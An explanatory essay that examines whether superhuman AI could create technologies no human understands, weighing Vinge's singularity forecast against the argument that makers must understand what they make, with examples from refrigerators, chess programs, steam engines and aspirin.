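# Can AI Bring About Technologies That Humans Cannot Understand?

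## What the claim says, and what it means to understand a technology

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) hold that machines more capable than people will one day produce technologies that no human can understand. The idea is older than the present AI industry. Science-fiction writers raised it first, and in the 1990s it became part of a more or less scholarly debate about what would follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. Critics have raised several objections. One, the maker premise, is that whoever brings a technology about must understand it, so a technology beyond understanding could never appear. Whether this objection conflicts with the forecast depends on what "understand" means, and people use the word for things as different as door handles and quantum mechanics.

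### The forecast

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented the best-known version of the forecast at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, but humans pulled far ahead because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such trials much faster would pull ahead of humans in the same way, then build still more intelligent successors on a shorter timescale. Vinge called this turning point the Singularity. He gave few details about the technology that would come after it because writers who made their living imagining specific future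 technologies had come up against "an opaque wall across the future".

He also distinguished a mind that is merely fast from a mind of a different kind. He used "weak superhumanity" to mean something like a human mind running at a much higher clock speed. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than that, though he found it hard to say what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

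Five years later the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and he reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thirteen did. The claim that superhumans would be unknowable drew the most criticism, and Vinge softened it in his replies. He now wrote that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and he thought this mild form of the claim very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he had come to take seriously a more level-headed picture, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman is no deeper than a person and draws on extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and said he could hardly object to the refined wording. The refined claim is much easier to accept because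 "less understandable" is a matter of degree, and a jet engine is already less understandable than a plough.

The version about weapons comes from a 2014 opinion piece in The Independent, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. It was written by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that no physical law rules out arrangements of particles that compute better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. They wrote that one can imagine such technology outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, or "developing weapons we cannot even understand". They gave no date or probability for this.

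Vinge was talking about progress as a whole and the minds behind it, while Hawking and his co-authors were talking about devices. A visitor might find a foreign civilisation baffling and still work out how its pumps operate, so the claim about devices needs its own argument.

### Incomprehensible and unpredictable

Much of the 1990s debate conflated the claim that people could not foresee the world after superhuman intelligence with the claim that they could not understand it. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg separates nine meanings of "singularity". In the one he calls "prediction horizon", rapid change or the arrival of superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge and experience. He lists Vinge as its proponent, and Vinge agreed that it was part of what he had wanted to convey. But a prediction horizon limits only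 what people can know in advance, so they may still be able to understand a technology once it exists. For example, nobody in 1600 could have forecast the refrigerator, but teenagers now learn how it works at technical colleges.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen commentators of 1998, doubted that unpredictability belonged in the definition of the singularity. He pointed out that unpredictability is a very strong claim, since it implies that people not only lack knowledge of the later world but cannot obtain it. He also described a case in which people could predict a future they did not understand. If they knew that future beings wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, they could forecast that matter would gradually take on whatever structure served that goal. They might still be unable to compute the structure or imagine what such pleasure feels like. Bostrom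 argued that posthumans could be as far beyond us in that respect as we are beyond goldfish, and we could still make useful predictions about them.

The programmer Hal Finney made a similar argument about insects in an email discussion that September (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). A butterfly does not understand people, but its instinct to avoid large animals, including people with nets, amounts to a model of human behaviour that is good enough for the butterfly's needs. The instincts of lice and cockroaches model human behaviour even better.

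Chess provides an example of the opposite case, in which people understand how a machine works but can't predict what it will do. IBM's computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed a procedure that its engineers had written and could explain. It listed the legal moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, scored the resulting positions, and picked the move that left the opponent with the least good answer. But in a difficult position, none of the engineers could have named its next move without running the machine or doing the same calculation by hand. Anyone who could would have been playing at Kasparov's level.

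Whether a device surprises people is a separate question from whether anyone can explain it. A surprising device may turn out to have a simple explanation, and nobody may know why a device works even if it behaves the same way every day.

### Technology, agent, opacity

In *Technological Understanding*, de Jong and De Haro (2025) define a technological artefact as a designed object with a physical structure *X* that produces a physical phenomenon *P* and so achieves a direct aim *a*. They write this as a triple, ⟨*X*, *P*, *a*⟩. The direct aim serves an ultimate aim *A*, which lies outside the artefact and which a quite different artefact might also serve. In a kitchen refrigerator, *X* is an insulated box with a compressor, a valve and a closed loop of pipe. *P* is the movement of heat out of the box and into the room. The direct aim is an interior at about 4 °C, and the ultimate aim is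 to keep food from spoiling, which salting it would also serve.

The word "designed" in this definition excludes useful things that arose without a designer, which settles part of the dispute by definition alone. A broader definition avoids this by counting as a technology any device, material or procedure that reliably serves a practical purpose and that people or machines can produce again, whatever its origin. Under this definition, baker's yeast is a technology even though nobody designed it.

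An agent is something that has aims and acts because it expects its actions to serve them. A refrigeration engineer is an agent, but natural selection is not, because it has no aims or expectations. A refrigerator's thermostat is at best a marginal case, since it starts the compressor when the air inside warms up but doesn't expect this to keep the food cold.

A system is opaque, or a "black box", when its users or makers cannot follow its inner steps, though they may see what goes in and what comes out. Opacity is always relative to somebody, and de Jong and De Haro make the same point about its opposite, intelligibility, noting that one artefact can be intelligible to one user and a black box to another. Most owners of a refrigerator cannot follow what happens behind the panel, while a repair technician follows it easily. A description of a system as opaque is therefore incomplete unless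 it specifies who cannot follow it. It is also a much weaker claim than that nobody could understand the system, because people can sometimes overcome opacity by opening the system up or by learning how it works.

### Grades of understanding

Someone who only uses a refrigerator knows a fair amount about it. They know that the door should stay shut, that hot soup warms the food next to it, and that milk will survive a power cut of an hour or two. They learn all this by using the refrigerator in familiar conditions, without needing to know why it gets cold.

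A worker who builds refrigerators from instructions knows other things, such as how to braze the joints, pump the air out of the loop, add the specified mass of refrigerant and test for leaks. A worker who follows the instructions exactly will make good refrigerators even while believing that the compressor manufactures cold. But if the supplier sends pipe of a different diameter, the worker can't tell which other steps have to change, because the instructions don't cover that and the worker knows only the instructions.

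Operational understanding of a thing means knowing how to use it or make it, even if only from instructions, and knowing what it will do in familiar conditions.

Explanatory understanding means grasping why a thing works well enough to say what would happen if its parts or conditions were different. In a refrigerator, liquid refrigerant passes through a narrow valve into a stretch of pipe at low pressure, where it boils at a temperature colder than the food. Boiling absorbs heat from inside the box. The compressor draws off the vapour and squeezes it until it is hotter than the kitchen. In the coil at the back, the vapour gives its heat to the room, turns back into liquid and returns to the valve. A person who understands this can work out what a refrigerator will do in situations they have never seen. For example, they can tell that running one with its door open will warm a closed kitchen,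 because the coil releases all the heat that the box took in, and the electricity that drives the compressor also ends up as heat.

Redesign requires more. Suppose a new law bans the refrigerant. A substitute boils at different pressures, so it may require a different compressor and pipes of a different width. It may not mix with the old lubricating oil, and if it is flammable, the electrical switches may have to change too. A physics student who can explain the cycle perfectly could still get all of this wrong. The student may also be unable to build the refrigerator, which the worker can do, so the grades of understanding do not form a strict order. Redesign is still a severe test of explanatory understanding, because a designer who is wrong about the effects of a change will produce a refrigerator that does not cool properly.

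### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher Henk de Regt treats explanatory understanding as a skill, which others can test, rather than a feeling of seeing how something works. As de Jong and De Haro report his criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they "can recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can tell without writing an equation that squeezing it quickly will heat it. De Regt offers this as a sufficient test and allows for others. He also holds that intelligibility depends on the community, since a theory can suit the skills and background knowledge of some scientists but not others. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and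 does not contradict itself.

De Jong and De Haro apply the criterion to artefacts. An artefact is intelligible to a person who can recognise the characteristic consequences of its operation without operating it. For example, a technician who hears that dust has blocked the coil at the back of a refrigerator knows that the compressor will run longer and the food will get warmer. Their own example is magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A radiologist can anticipate how changing the settings will alter the image without running every possible scan.

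On this account, technological understanding is the ability to realise a practical aim by using an artefact, where "use" includes design. Strictly speaking, what one understands is how to achieve the aim. Doctors have technological understanding of how to examine organs without cutting, because they can do it with MRI scanners. Nobody yet has full technological understanding of how to speed up drug discovery by quantum computing, because no adequate machine exists, even though physicists understand the quantum phenomena involved. Designers still have to work out which structure to use, for which phenomenon and for which aim.

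How much the ability demands depends on whether the aim and the artefact are already fixed. In ordinary operation both are fixed, and a person only has to connect them. In design the aim is fixed but the artefact is open, and in innovation both are open. Design requires the ability to reason about how changing the structure would change the phenomenon, and therefore whether the aim would be fulfilled. De Jong and De Haro conclude that successful design always demonstrates technological understanding, which is close to the maker premise, at least for artefacts that have a designer.

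The account sets a low minimum for technological understanding. Anyone who can use a refrigerator to keep milk cold has some, and by the same standard an army would understand a weapon that it could aim and fire with the results it expected. Hawking and his co-authors presumably thought soldiers would be able to fire the weapon, but they may have meant that nobody could foresee what it would do, even in normal use. That would be a frightening failure of operational understanding. The more natural reading is that people could see what the weapon does but not why, in which case the forecast concerns explanatory understanding.

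### One person or many, in practice or in principle

"No human can understand it" is also ambiguous because it could mean that no single person can understand the technology or that people can't understand it even collectively. In a 1998 email discussion among Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan said he already heard people say that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He inferred that companies are already superintelligences of a kind, since they can produce things too big for one mind to grasp.

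Most experts could not fully explain even a refrigerator on their own. One specialist knows the chemistry of the refrigerant, another the windings of the motor, and a third the electronics of the thermostat. A community understands such a device if, for each part, some member can explain it, and if members can also explain how the parts affect one another. The second condition matters because a new refrigerant may attack the varnish on the motor's windings, which neither the chemist nor the motor engineer would predict by studying only their own part. If the claim means that no individual will understand the whole of some future machine, it is arguably already true of airliners. The claim is startling if it means that no group of humans, however large, could understand the machine by dividing the work among themselves.

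A technology can be beyond human understanding in practice or in principle. It is beyond understanding in practice if limits of time, size, effort or present knowledge keep every human from understanding it. It is beyond understanding in principle if no human could understand it, whatever time, teaching and tools were available. The best natural philosopher of 1600 could not have understood a working refrigerator, because he had no theory of heat and no knowledge of electric motors, but a few years of lessons would have changed that. A goldfish could not understand the refrigerator even with lessons. Vinge liked the goldfish comparison, and in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, an interview from 2008, he observed that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

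Vinge's two sorts of superhumanity may fall on different sides of the line between limits in practice and limits in principle. A weakly superhuman mind thinks as people do, only faster. It could produce more engineering in a month than a person could read in a lifetime, which would limit human understanding in practice, but a patient reader could still understand any given page. Only strong superhumanity makes a limit in principle plausible. Vinge's milder phrase of 1998, "less understandable", is compatible with either kind of limit.

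The two claims also need different evidence. If nobody today can explain a device, it is beyond understanding in practice, for now. Showing that it is beyond understanding in principle takes an argument about what human minds can and cannot do. The physicist David Deutsch, who calls people "universal explainers", denies that anything explicable is beyond them. Any such argument also has to specify which humans it covers, because a technology could be beyond an unaltered person with good teachers and a computer but not beyond a descendant with an enhanced brain. In the 2008 interview, Vinge allowed that his claims of unintelligibility might be right and still be moot if people became smarter themselves along the way.

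## The argument that a maker must understand what it makes

The maker premise is one line of a longer argument, which is easier to judge with all its lines written out:

1. For every technology, some agent brought it about.
2. An agent can bring about only what it understands.
3. So for every technology, some agent understands it.
4. So no technology is incomprehensible.

Line 2 is the maker premise. The numbered argument is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed below defends all four lines. Several defended something close to line 2, mostly while arguing about other subjects, such as God, history or checkers.

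The closest modern statement of this argument comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that it may well be impossible in principle for people to make a machine if they "cannot comprehend sooner or later" the elements of its behaviour. But he warned that they might not comprehend the machine until long after it had finished its task, or even within any given number of generations. He also rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in.

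Arthur Samuel, an IBM computer scientist known for his checkers program, defended that saying in the same journal four months later. He wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel was writing about intentions and instructions, and he did not claim that programmers understand everything their programs produce. Anyone who wants the maker premise has to add that claim.

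### Older relatives

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguished people with only experience, who know that a method works, from masters of a craft, who also know why. So he allowed that some people make things without knowing why their methods work, and he would have accepted the maker premise only for the masters, if at all.

The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico comes closer. In a 1710 book on the ancient wisdom of the Italians, he held that the true and the made are convertible, which means roughly that to know something fully is to have made it. God knows nature completely because God made it. People know geometry completely because they make up its figures and definitions, but they know nature only from the outside. In the *New Science*, first published in 1725, Vico extended this idea to history, arguing that people can understand laws, marriages and cities because people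 made them.

The objection to the forecast relies on Vico's principle that whoever makes a thing understands it. But Vico also held that people don't fully understand what they didn't make, which supports the forecast. A device invented by a machine would be like nature in Vico's account, something humans did not make and so could not fully understand.

Vico also did not think that the founders of marriage or cities understood what they were founding. They pursued narrower and often baser ends, and the institutions grew out of that. He thought scholars could understand these institutions much later because they had the same kind of mind as the founders. So his claim about history is that humans can come to understand what humans have made, which is closer to Wiener's "sooner or later" than to the maker premise.

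René Descartes's causal principle is more abstract. In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), he argued that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. He thought that reality comes in degrees, so that God, an infinite substance, has more of it than a finite substance such as a stone or a human mind, and a stone has more than one of its properties, such as its shape. He applied the principle to ideas too, arguing that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents its object as having. He used this to argue from his idea of God to God's existence.

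None of this requires a cause to understand anything. A fire can heat a pan without understanding heat. But one of Descartes's examples comes near the maker premise. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he imagined a person who has the idea of a very intricate machine, and asked whether they had seen such a machine, studied mechanics closely, or been clever enough to think of it unaided. In any case, he held, the original cause must really contain all the intricacy that the idea only represents. If "contain the intricacy" means "understand the design", this gives something like the maker premise. The example doesn't require that reading, since a person who has seen a machine can picture it without understanding how it works.

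Early readers of the *Meditations* raised counterexamples. Marin Mersenne, a friar and mathematician who gathered their comments, passed on the objection that sun, rain and earth, which are not alive, produce flies and plants. Descartes answered that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack. He added that if they did have one, it must have come from somewhere else, and sun, rain and earth were not the whole cause. This second reply would protect the principle against any counterexample, because a defender can always suppose a further cause that supplies whatever the known causes lack.

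The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked a cruder idea, that only a big, clever thing can make a lesser thing, as a potter makes a pot. He called this the "trickle-down" theory of creation and thought it natural but false. He liked to quote a Victorian critic of Darwin who found it absurd that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett accepted that description of the theory as a fair summary of what Darwin had discovered.

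Unlike the maker premise, the trickle-down theory ranks makers above their products. An engineer could believe that engineers must understand whatever they build and still expect to build a machine cleverer than any engineer. The trickle-down theory rules out such a machine, so the forecast would fail earlier, at the step where people build a superhuman inventor. A ranking also carries down a chain of makers. If people rank above every machine they build, and those machines rank above everything they build, then people rank above all of it. Understanding does not carry down a chain in this way, which is a problem for the numbered argument.

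### From "some agent" to "some human"

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. Whether line 4 follows from line 3 depends on what "incomprehensible" means. If it means that no agent can understand the technology, line 4 follows. But the forecast is about humans, so an argument against it has to conclude that for every technology, some human understands it or could.

The difference is easy to see in logical notation. Let *T*(*x*) mean that *x* is a technology, *U*(*a*, *x*) that agent *a* understands *x*, and *H*(*a*) that *a* is human. Lines 1 and 2 together yield

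∀*x* (*T*(*x*) → ∃*a* *U*(*a*, *x*)),

which says that for every technology there is an agent that understands it. The claim about humans is

∀*x* (*T*(*x*) → ∃*a* (*H*(*a*) ∧ *U*(*a*, *x*))),

which says that for every technology there is an agent that is human and understands it. The extra *H*(*a*) makes this a stronger claim, and nothing in lines 1 to 3 mentions humans.

A small world is enough to separate the two. It contains one human, Ann, and two technologies, a machine and a pump. Ann built the machine, and the machine invented the pump.

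| Technology | Who brought it about | Who understands it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Ann | Ann |
| The pump | The machine | The machine |

Each technology has a maker, and each maker understands what it made, so lines 1, 2 and 3 are true. Yet no human understands the pump. Ann understands the machine and the machine understands the pump, but it doesn't follow that Ann understands the pump. The example leaves open whether anyone could build such a machine, and whether Ann could learn about the pump if the machine taught her. It shows only that lines 1 to 3 give no reason to rule out a pump she could never understand.

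The example doesn't depend on computers. *God's Machines* (Wheeler, 2008) discusses Descartes's view that living bodies are machines designed by God. On this view, a horse's maker understands it perfectly, yet seventeenth-century anatomists could not explain how most of it worked.

A defender could close the gap by adding that all makers are human. Until recently this was a safe assumption about inventors, but the forecast is that some inventors will not be human, so adding it assumes the answer. A defender could instead add that for anything an agent can understand, some human can understand it too. This would follow from David Deutsch's view that people are universal explainers. But someone who accepts Deutsch's view hardly needs the maker premise, because if people can understand anything that has an explanation, it doesn't matter who built it. At most, the maker premise could still show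 that the technology has an explanation, because its maker already has one.

Even where every maker is human, line 3 should be that some agent understands each technology or once did. This is compatible with nobody understanding some technologies today. Similarly, scribes on Bronze Age Crete could presumably read the tablets they wrote in the script that scholars call Linear A, but nobody alive can read them.

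### What "understand" has to mean

Suppose that understanding a thing just is being able to produce it. The maker premise then means that an agent can bring about only what it is able to bring about. That is true by definition, but it excludes almost nothing. Even the worker who thinks that the compressor manufactures cold understands refrigerators by this standard. Line 3 then means that for every technology, some agent is or was able to make it. The weapon that Hawking and his co-authors imagined would pass this test, since the machine that developed it would be able to make it.

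Operational understanding also requires the maker to know how the thing will ordinarily behave. With this requirement, the premise does rule something out, because a new device can surprise its inventor when first switched on. But the inventor can usually learn how it behaves from a few days of trials, and may then be no closer to knowing why. The premise therefore still rules out very few of the technologies the forecasters had in mind.

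If the maker must have explanatory understanding, the premise could now conflict with the forecast, but it also becomes a factual claim. Because it uses the words "can" and "only", one agent that brought about a working technology without understanding why it worked would be enough to refute it.

The refrigerator worker looks like such an agent. A defender will answer that the worker only brings about copies, and that the person who brought about the design did understand it. That is reasonable, since a town council that pays for a bridge also brings it about in a loose sense, and nobody expects councillors to understand bridges. So "bring about" has to mean something like "originate" or "settle the design of". The dispute is then about whether anyone has ever originated or improved a technology without being able to explain it, which is a question for historians and experimenters. *Causal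 understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* reports an experiment in which technologies improved over several generations although none of the designers had an accurate or complete understanding of how they worked. An incomplete understanding is still some understanding, so this result contradicts the argument only if makers must understand a device well enough to explain it.

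Much of the argument's appeal probably comes from a change in the meaning of "understand" between the premise and the conclusion, since no single meaning makes the premise undeniable and the conclusion reassuring. The premise is undeniable when the word means "be able to make", while the conclusion is reassuring when it means "be able to explain".

In a 2019 conversation in Shevlin's *Interview with Daniel Dennett*, Dennett gave school as another reason why people find the premise obvious. He said that children go to school to comprehend things so that they can become competent, and grow up regarding comprehension as "the source and guarantor of our competence". Dennett thought that the order is very often the reverse, even in mathematics, where pupils need to be fluent in counting and multiplying before they can really understand the subject. He called the general phenomenon "competence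 without comprehension".

Dennett's *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason to be wary of dismissing cases, as a defender might, on the grounds that making something obviously requires understanding it. Descartes predicted that no machine could ever reply sensibly to what people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Chatbots have since made that prediction look rash. Dennett thought Descartes had the clockwork of his day in mind and could not have taken seriously a million tiny gears spinning millions of times a second. Dennett granted that some proofs of impossibility are sound, but he thought it was difficult to tell them "from mere failures of imagination". He wrote that philosophers traditionally try to do this with more analysis, while AI researchers build the thing and see what happens. The maker premise has no proof that would make building and observing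 unnecessary.

### When the maker is a machine

Suppose that an AI invents a device and no human can explain how it works. If the AI understands the device, the case doesn't refute the maker premise, but humans still can't understand the device, just as Ann couldn't understand the pump. If the AI doesn't understand the device, it has brought about something it doesn't understand, and the maker premise is false. Settling the hard question of whether AI systems understand anything therefore wouldn't help a defender of the objection.

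The AI might also understand only part of the device. For example, it might be able to explain the fuel supply but not why the nozzle has to be that shape. Then the premise that a maker must understand what it makes is false for the nozzle. The premise holds for the fuel supply, but that doesn't show that humans can understand the fuel supply too.

Some people will say that an AI is no more an agent than a thermostat is. If that means no one brought the device about, line 1 is false, because the device is a technology that no agent brought about. If it means the people who ran the AI brought the device about, the maker premise is false, because by assumption they can't explain it.

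This reasoning supposes that the device exists, so it is not evidence that one will ever exist. People who doubt the forecast may still be right. They might argue that machines will not out-invent people, or that people could learn to understand whatever a machine invented, but they would have to support those claims directly, because the maker premise supports neither.

### Repairs

A defender can limit the claim to deliberate invention, and say that an agent that sets out to invent something and chooses each part for a reason must understand the result. This is much more plausible than the claim about all making, since an engineer who picks a narrow valve to lower the pressure knows what the valve is for. De Jong and De Haro hold a similar view, that successful design always demonstrates technological understanding.

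The drawback is that line 1 has to change to match, becoming the claim that every technology was deliberately invented by some agent. Baker's yeast is an exception, and some cases are hard to classify. A potter who wants a blue glaze might fire two hundred mixtures of ash and ore and keep the recipe that comes out blue. She is certainly trying to make a blue glaze, but she does not choose the ingredients for reasons, and she may have no idea why her recipe works when the one next to it comes out brown. She does need to be able to recognise blue. A modest version of the maker premise may therefore be true, namely that an agent who deliberately makes a thing for a purpose must have some way of telling whether it serves that purpose, which is much less than being able to explain it.

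Restricting the premise to deliberate invention also doesn't show that humans would understand what an AI invents. An AI that chose every part of a new weapon for a good reason would satisfy the restricted premise, but people might still not understand the weapon.

The other common repair addresses that gap by treating the AI as an instrument and the people who built it as the real makers of whatever it invents, so that all makers are human after all. Samuel's remarks about intentions suggest this view, as does an argument by the philosopher Susan Wolf about an android. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* presents the argument as follows: the android acts only as its program has it choose, so it merely carries out its programmer's plans. But that argument concerns whether the android is free and responsible, and people can be responsible for something they don't understand.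 The builders of an AI might deserve all the blame for what its weapon does and still be unable to explain the weapon. Their plans may also not include the invention itself. If a company plans to have a program search for a compound that lowers blood pressure, the plan contains a goal and a search method, but no compound.

The checkers programs of the 1950s are an early example of how far programmers understood what they had made. Wiener described a simple game-playing machine that gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, then chooses the play with the highest total. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review the record of past games, works out which weights would have best matched winning rather than losing, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and instruction, such machines were markedly better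 at checkers than the people who had programmed them. They remained clumsy in the endgame, because they used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one.

The programmer had chosen the factors and written the rule for adjusting the weights, but not chosen the final weights. Wiener concluded that programming this way deprives the designer of an "effective understanding" of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Samuel could fairly answer that the weights followed from rules he had specified. Both claims can be true, just as Deep Blue's engineers knew its procedure without knowing its next move. Checkers is a mild case against the maker premise, though, because the programmer could print out the weights afterwards and study them.

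Later software makes the argument harder to defend. Technology Liberation Front's *The Incoherent Singularity* (2008), a blog post sceptical of Vinge's idea, observed that Google performs computations that no person could reproduce or understand in any detail. Its author expected such cases to multiply as programmers relied more on adaptive techniques, and imagined that by 2050 humanity might collectively have no understanding of how computers ran the world's supply chain. The author saw this as the continuation of a decades-old trend and no reason to talk of a singularity. Another example in the post suggests that people can understand an inventor very well without understanding what the inventor knows. The author and his fiancée, a medical student, understood each other well enough to plan a marriage, but he could not follow most of what she said to other medical students.

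A defender who counts the builders' understanding therefore has to say what the builders must understand. If they only need to know the procedure that produced the device, they meet that requirement, but the forecast stands because it was about the device. If they must be able to explain the device itself, the repaired premise is again a factual claim, and it is less likely to be true than the original because the builders are a step further from the device than the AI is.

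The most defensible version of the argument is probably the one Wiener conceded in 1960, which requires only that makers can eventually understand their machines. It fits technologies that baffle people only for a time, as the refrigerator would have in 1600. *When Technology Ceases to Amaze*, in The New Atlantis, recounts the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's view that the television, the computer and the nuclear reactor would also once have baffled people. Students now learn how all three work.

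For the same reason, Wiener's version is compatible with a forecast that some technologies will be beyond understanding in practice, perhaps for generations. If true, it would rule out technologies that are beyond understanding in principle, at least among the machines that people make. But Wiener said only that it "may well be" true and gave no argument for it, and he was writing about machines that "we" make. Extending the claim to things that machines make would require some reason to think that human understanding has no limit.

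## Techniques that worked before anyone could explain them

People can improve a technology without knowing why the improvements work. They copy something useful, vary the copy, test it against the original, keep whichever does better, and repeat the process with that version. They only need to be able to tell which version did better, as the potter can by recognising blue.

### Copy, vary, test, keep

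Suppose a brewer's recipe involves 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to toast the barley and whether to stir the mash. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible recipes. At one brew a day, she would need about 2,870 years to try them all. But suppose also that the choices are independent, so that each one makes the beer better or worse by the same amount whatever she decides about the others. The quality of the beer is then a simple sum:

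*Q* = *c* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

Here *c* is the quality of her starting recipe, each *x* is 1 if she has made that change and 0 if she hasn't, and each *w* is how much the change raises or lowers the quality. She brews the starting recipe, makes one change, keeps it if the beer improves, undoes it if not, and goes on to the next. This takes 21 brews, one for the starting recipe and one for each change, so she finds the best of the million recipes in three weeks. She now knows that toasting the barley helps, but she may not know why.

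The shortcut fails when choices interact. Suppose that covering the vat spoils a hot brew but greatly improves a cool one, with these scores out of ten:

| | Vat open | Vat covered |
|---|---|---|
| Brew hot | 5 | 3 |
| Brew cooled | 4 | 9 |

Suppose a brewer's beer scores 5 when she brews it hot in an open vat. Covering the vat alone lowers the score to 3, and cooling the brew alone lowers it to 4, so she reverses each change. She never discovers that making both changes together would raise the score to 9.

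She could try changes two at a time. Twenty choices make 190 pairs, so with the starting recipe and the 20 single changes she would need 211 brews. Trying them three at a time would add 1,140 more. In the worst case, all 20 choices depend on one another like the digits of a combination lock, and a brew with 19 right choices tastes no better than one with none. She would then have to try about half a million recipes on average. Some knowledge of how brewing works could save her most of this effort. If she knew that the choices interact only in ten pairs, and knew which pairs, she could test the three untried settings of each pair and finish in 31 brews instead of 211.

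Testing is often harder than this. Beer varies with the weather, and a patient may recover whatever the doctor does. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, points out that even today it often takes careful statistics or experiments to see which of two medical or farming techniques works better. European doctors bled their patients for centuries, on the theory that illness came from an imbalance of the body's fluids. They copied one another faithfully and had plenty of patients, but no reliable way to see that bleeding usually did harm.

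Charles Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with plants and animals that people had bred. Pigeon fanciers had produced fantails, pouters and tumblers from the wild rock pigeon by choosing which birds to breed from. Neither they nor Darwin knew how parents pass on their traits. Darwin noted that some breeders changed a breed without meaning to, by keeping their best animals each year. He then argued that the same kind of change can happen without a breeder. Animals vary, their young resemble them, and they have more young than can survive, so variations that help an animal to survive and breed become more common. Over enough generations this can produce an eye. A high-yielding dairy cow is a more direct problem for the maker premise than an eye is, because natural selection is not an agent and so the eye has no maker, whereas farmers produced the cow long before anyone knew about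 genes.

Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" applies to both the eye and the cow. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compared a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família, which looks surprisingly similar. Gaudí had drawings and reasons for his design, and he instructed his builders. No termite has a plan or directs the others, and each responds only to what is near it. There are still good reasons for the mound's shape, which helps to ventilate it. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales" because nobody has to have thought of them. He drew a parallel with Alan Turing's work on computing, which showed that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett argued that comprehension comes in degrees and that evolution built it from competences that involved no comprehension.

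Dennett applied the idea to human products too. He liked a remark that the French philosopher Alain made in 1908 about the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copied existing boats. A bad boat sank after a voyage or two, so nobody copied it. Alain concluded that one could strictly say the sea made the boats, by choosing the ones that worked.

The comparison with evolution has limits. *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (Mokyr, 1998) describes techniques as sets of instructions that people repeat, alter, and keep or drop, but firms and households consciously do the selecting. People also tend to look for improvements where they feel a need for them, whereas mutations arise regardless of what would help. A boatbuilder who widens a hull because the last one capsized has at least a rough idea of what he is doing. The historical question is therefore how much inventors understood, and about what.

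### Steam, aspirin and ether

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, had a steam engine pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley by 1712. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston down. Experimenters had known since the mid-seventeenth century that air has weight and pushes hard against a vacuum, so people partly understood the engine. But nobody knew what heat was, how much work a given amount of coal could do, or whether that work had any limit.

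In the 1760s James Watt realised that the engine wasted steam by reheating a cylinder that the cold water had just cooled. He moved the condensing to a separate vessel, which greatly reduced the coal it burned. Watt understood this fault well, but he still had no general theory of heat engines. The French engineer Sadi Carnot took the main step towards one in 1824, when he argued that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. He reached this result while thinking of heat as an indestructible fluid, which is wrong. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, corrected the theory around 1850, nearly 140 years after the Dudley engine. In its modern form, the largest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

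η = 1 − *T*c / *T*h

where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of the hot and cold parts, measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, this comes to 1 − 303/373, or about 19 per cent. Newcomen's engines managed about 1 per cent at best.

Engineers kept improving the engine without this formula. From 1811 a mine manager named Joel Lean published monthly reports on the pumping engines of Cornwall, recording how much water each one raised per bushel of coal. Engineers could see whose engine did best and copy it. By the early 1840s the average engine did roughly three times as much work per bushel as when the reports began. The Cornish engineers had their own ideas about steam, but they used the published results to decide which ideas to keep.

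People knew much less about why aspirin worked. In 1763 Edward Stone, an Oxfordshire clergyman, told the Royal Society that powdered willow bark had relieved fevers in about fifty people. He had tried it partly because it tasted as bitter as Peruvian bark, an established fever remedy. He also thought cures often grow near the causes of disease, and willows grow in the damp places where fevers were common. Neither was a good reason, but willow bark contains a compound related to aspirin. In 1897 Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German firm Bayer, made a pure and stable form of acetylsalicylic acid, which Bayer began selling as aspirin in 1899.

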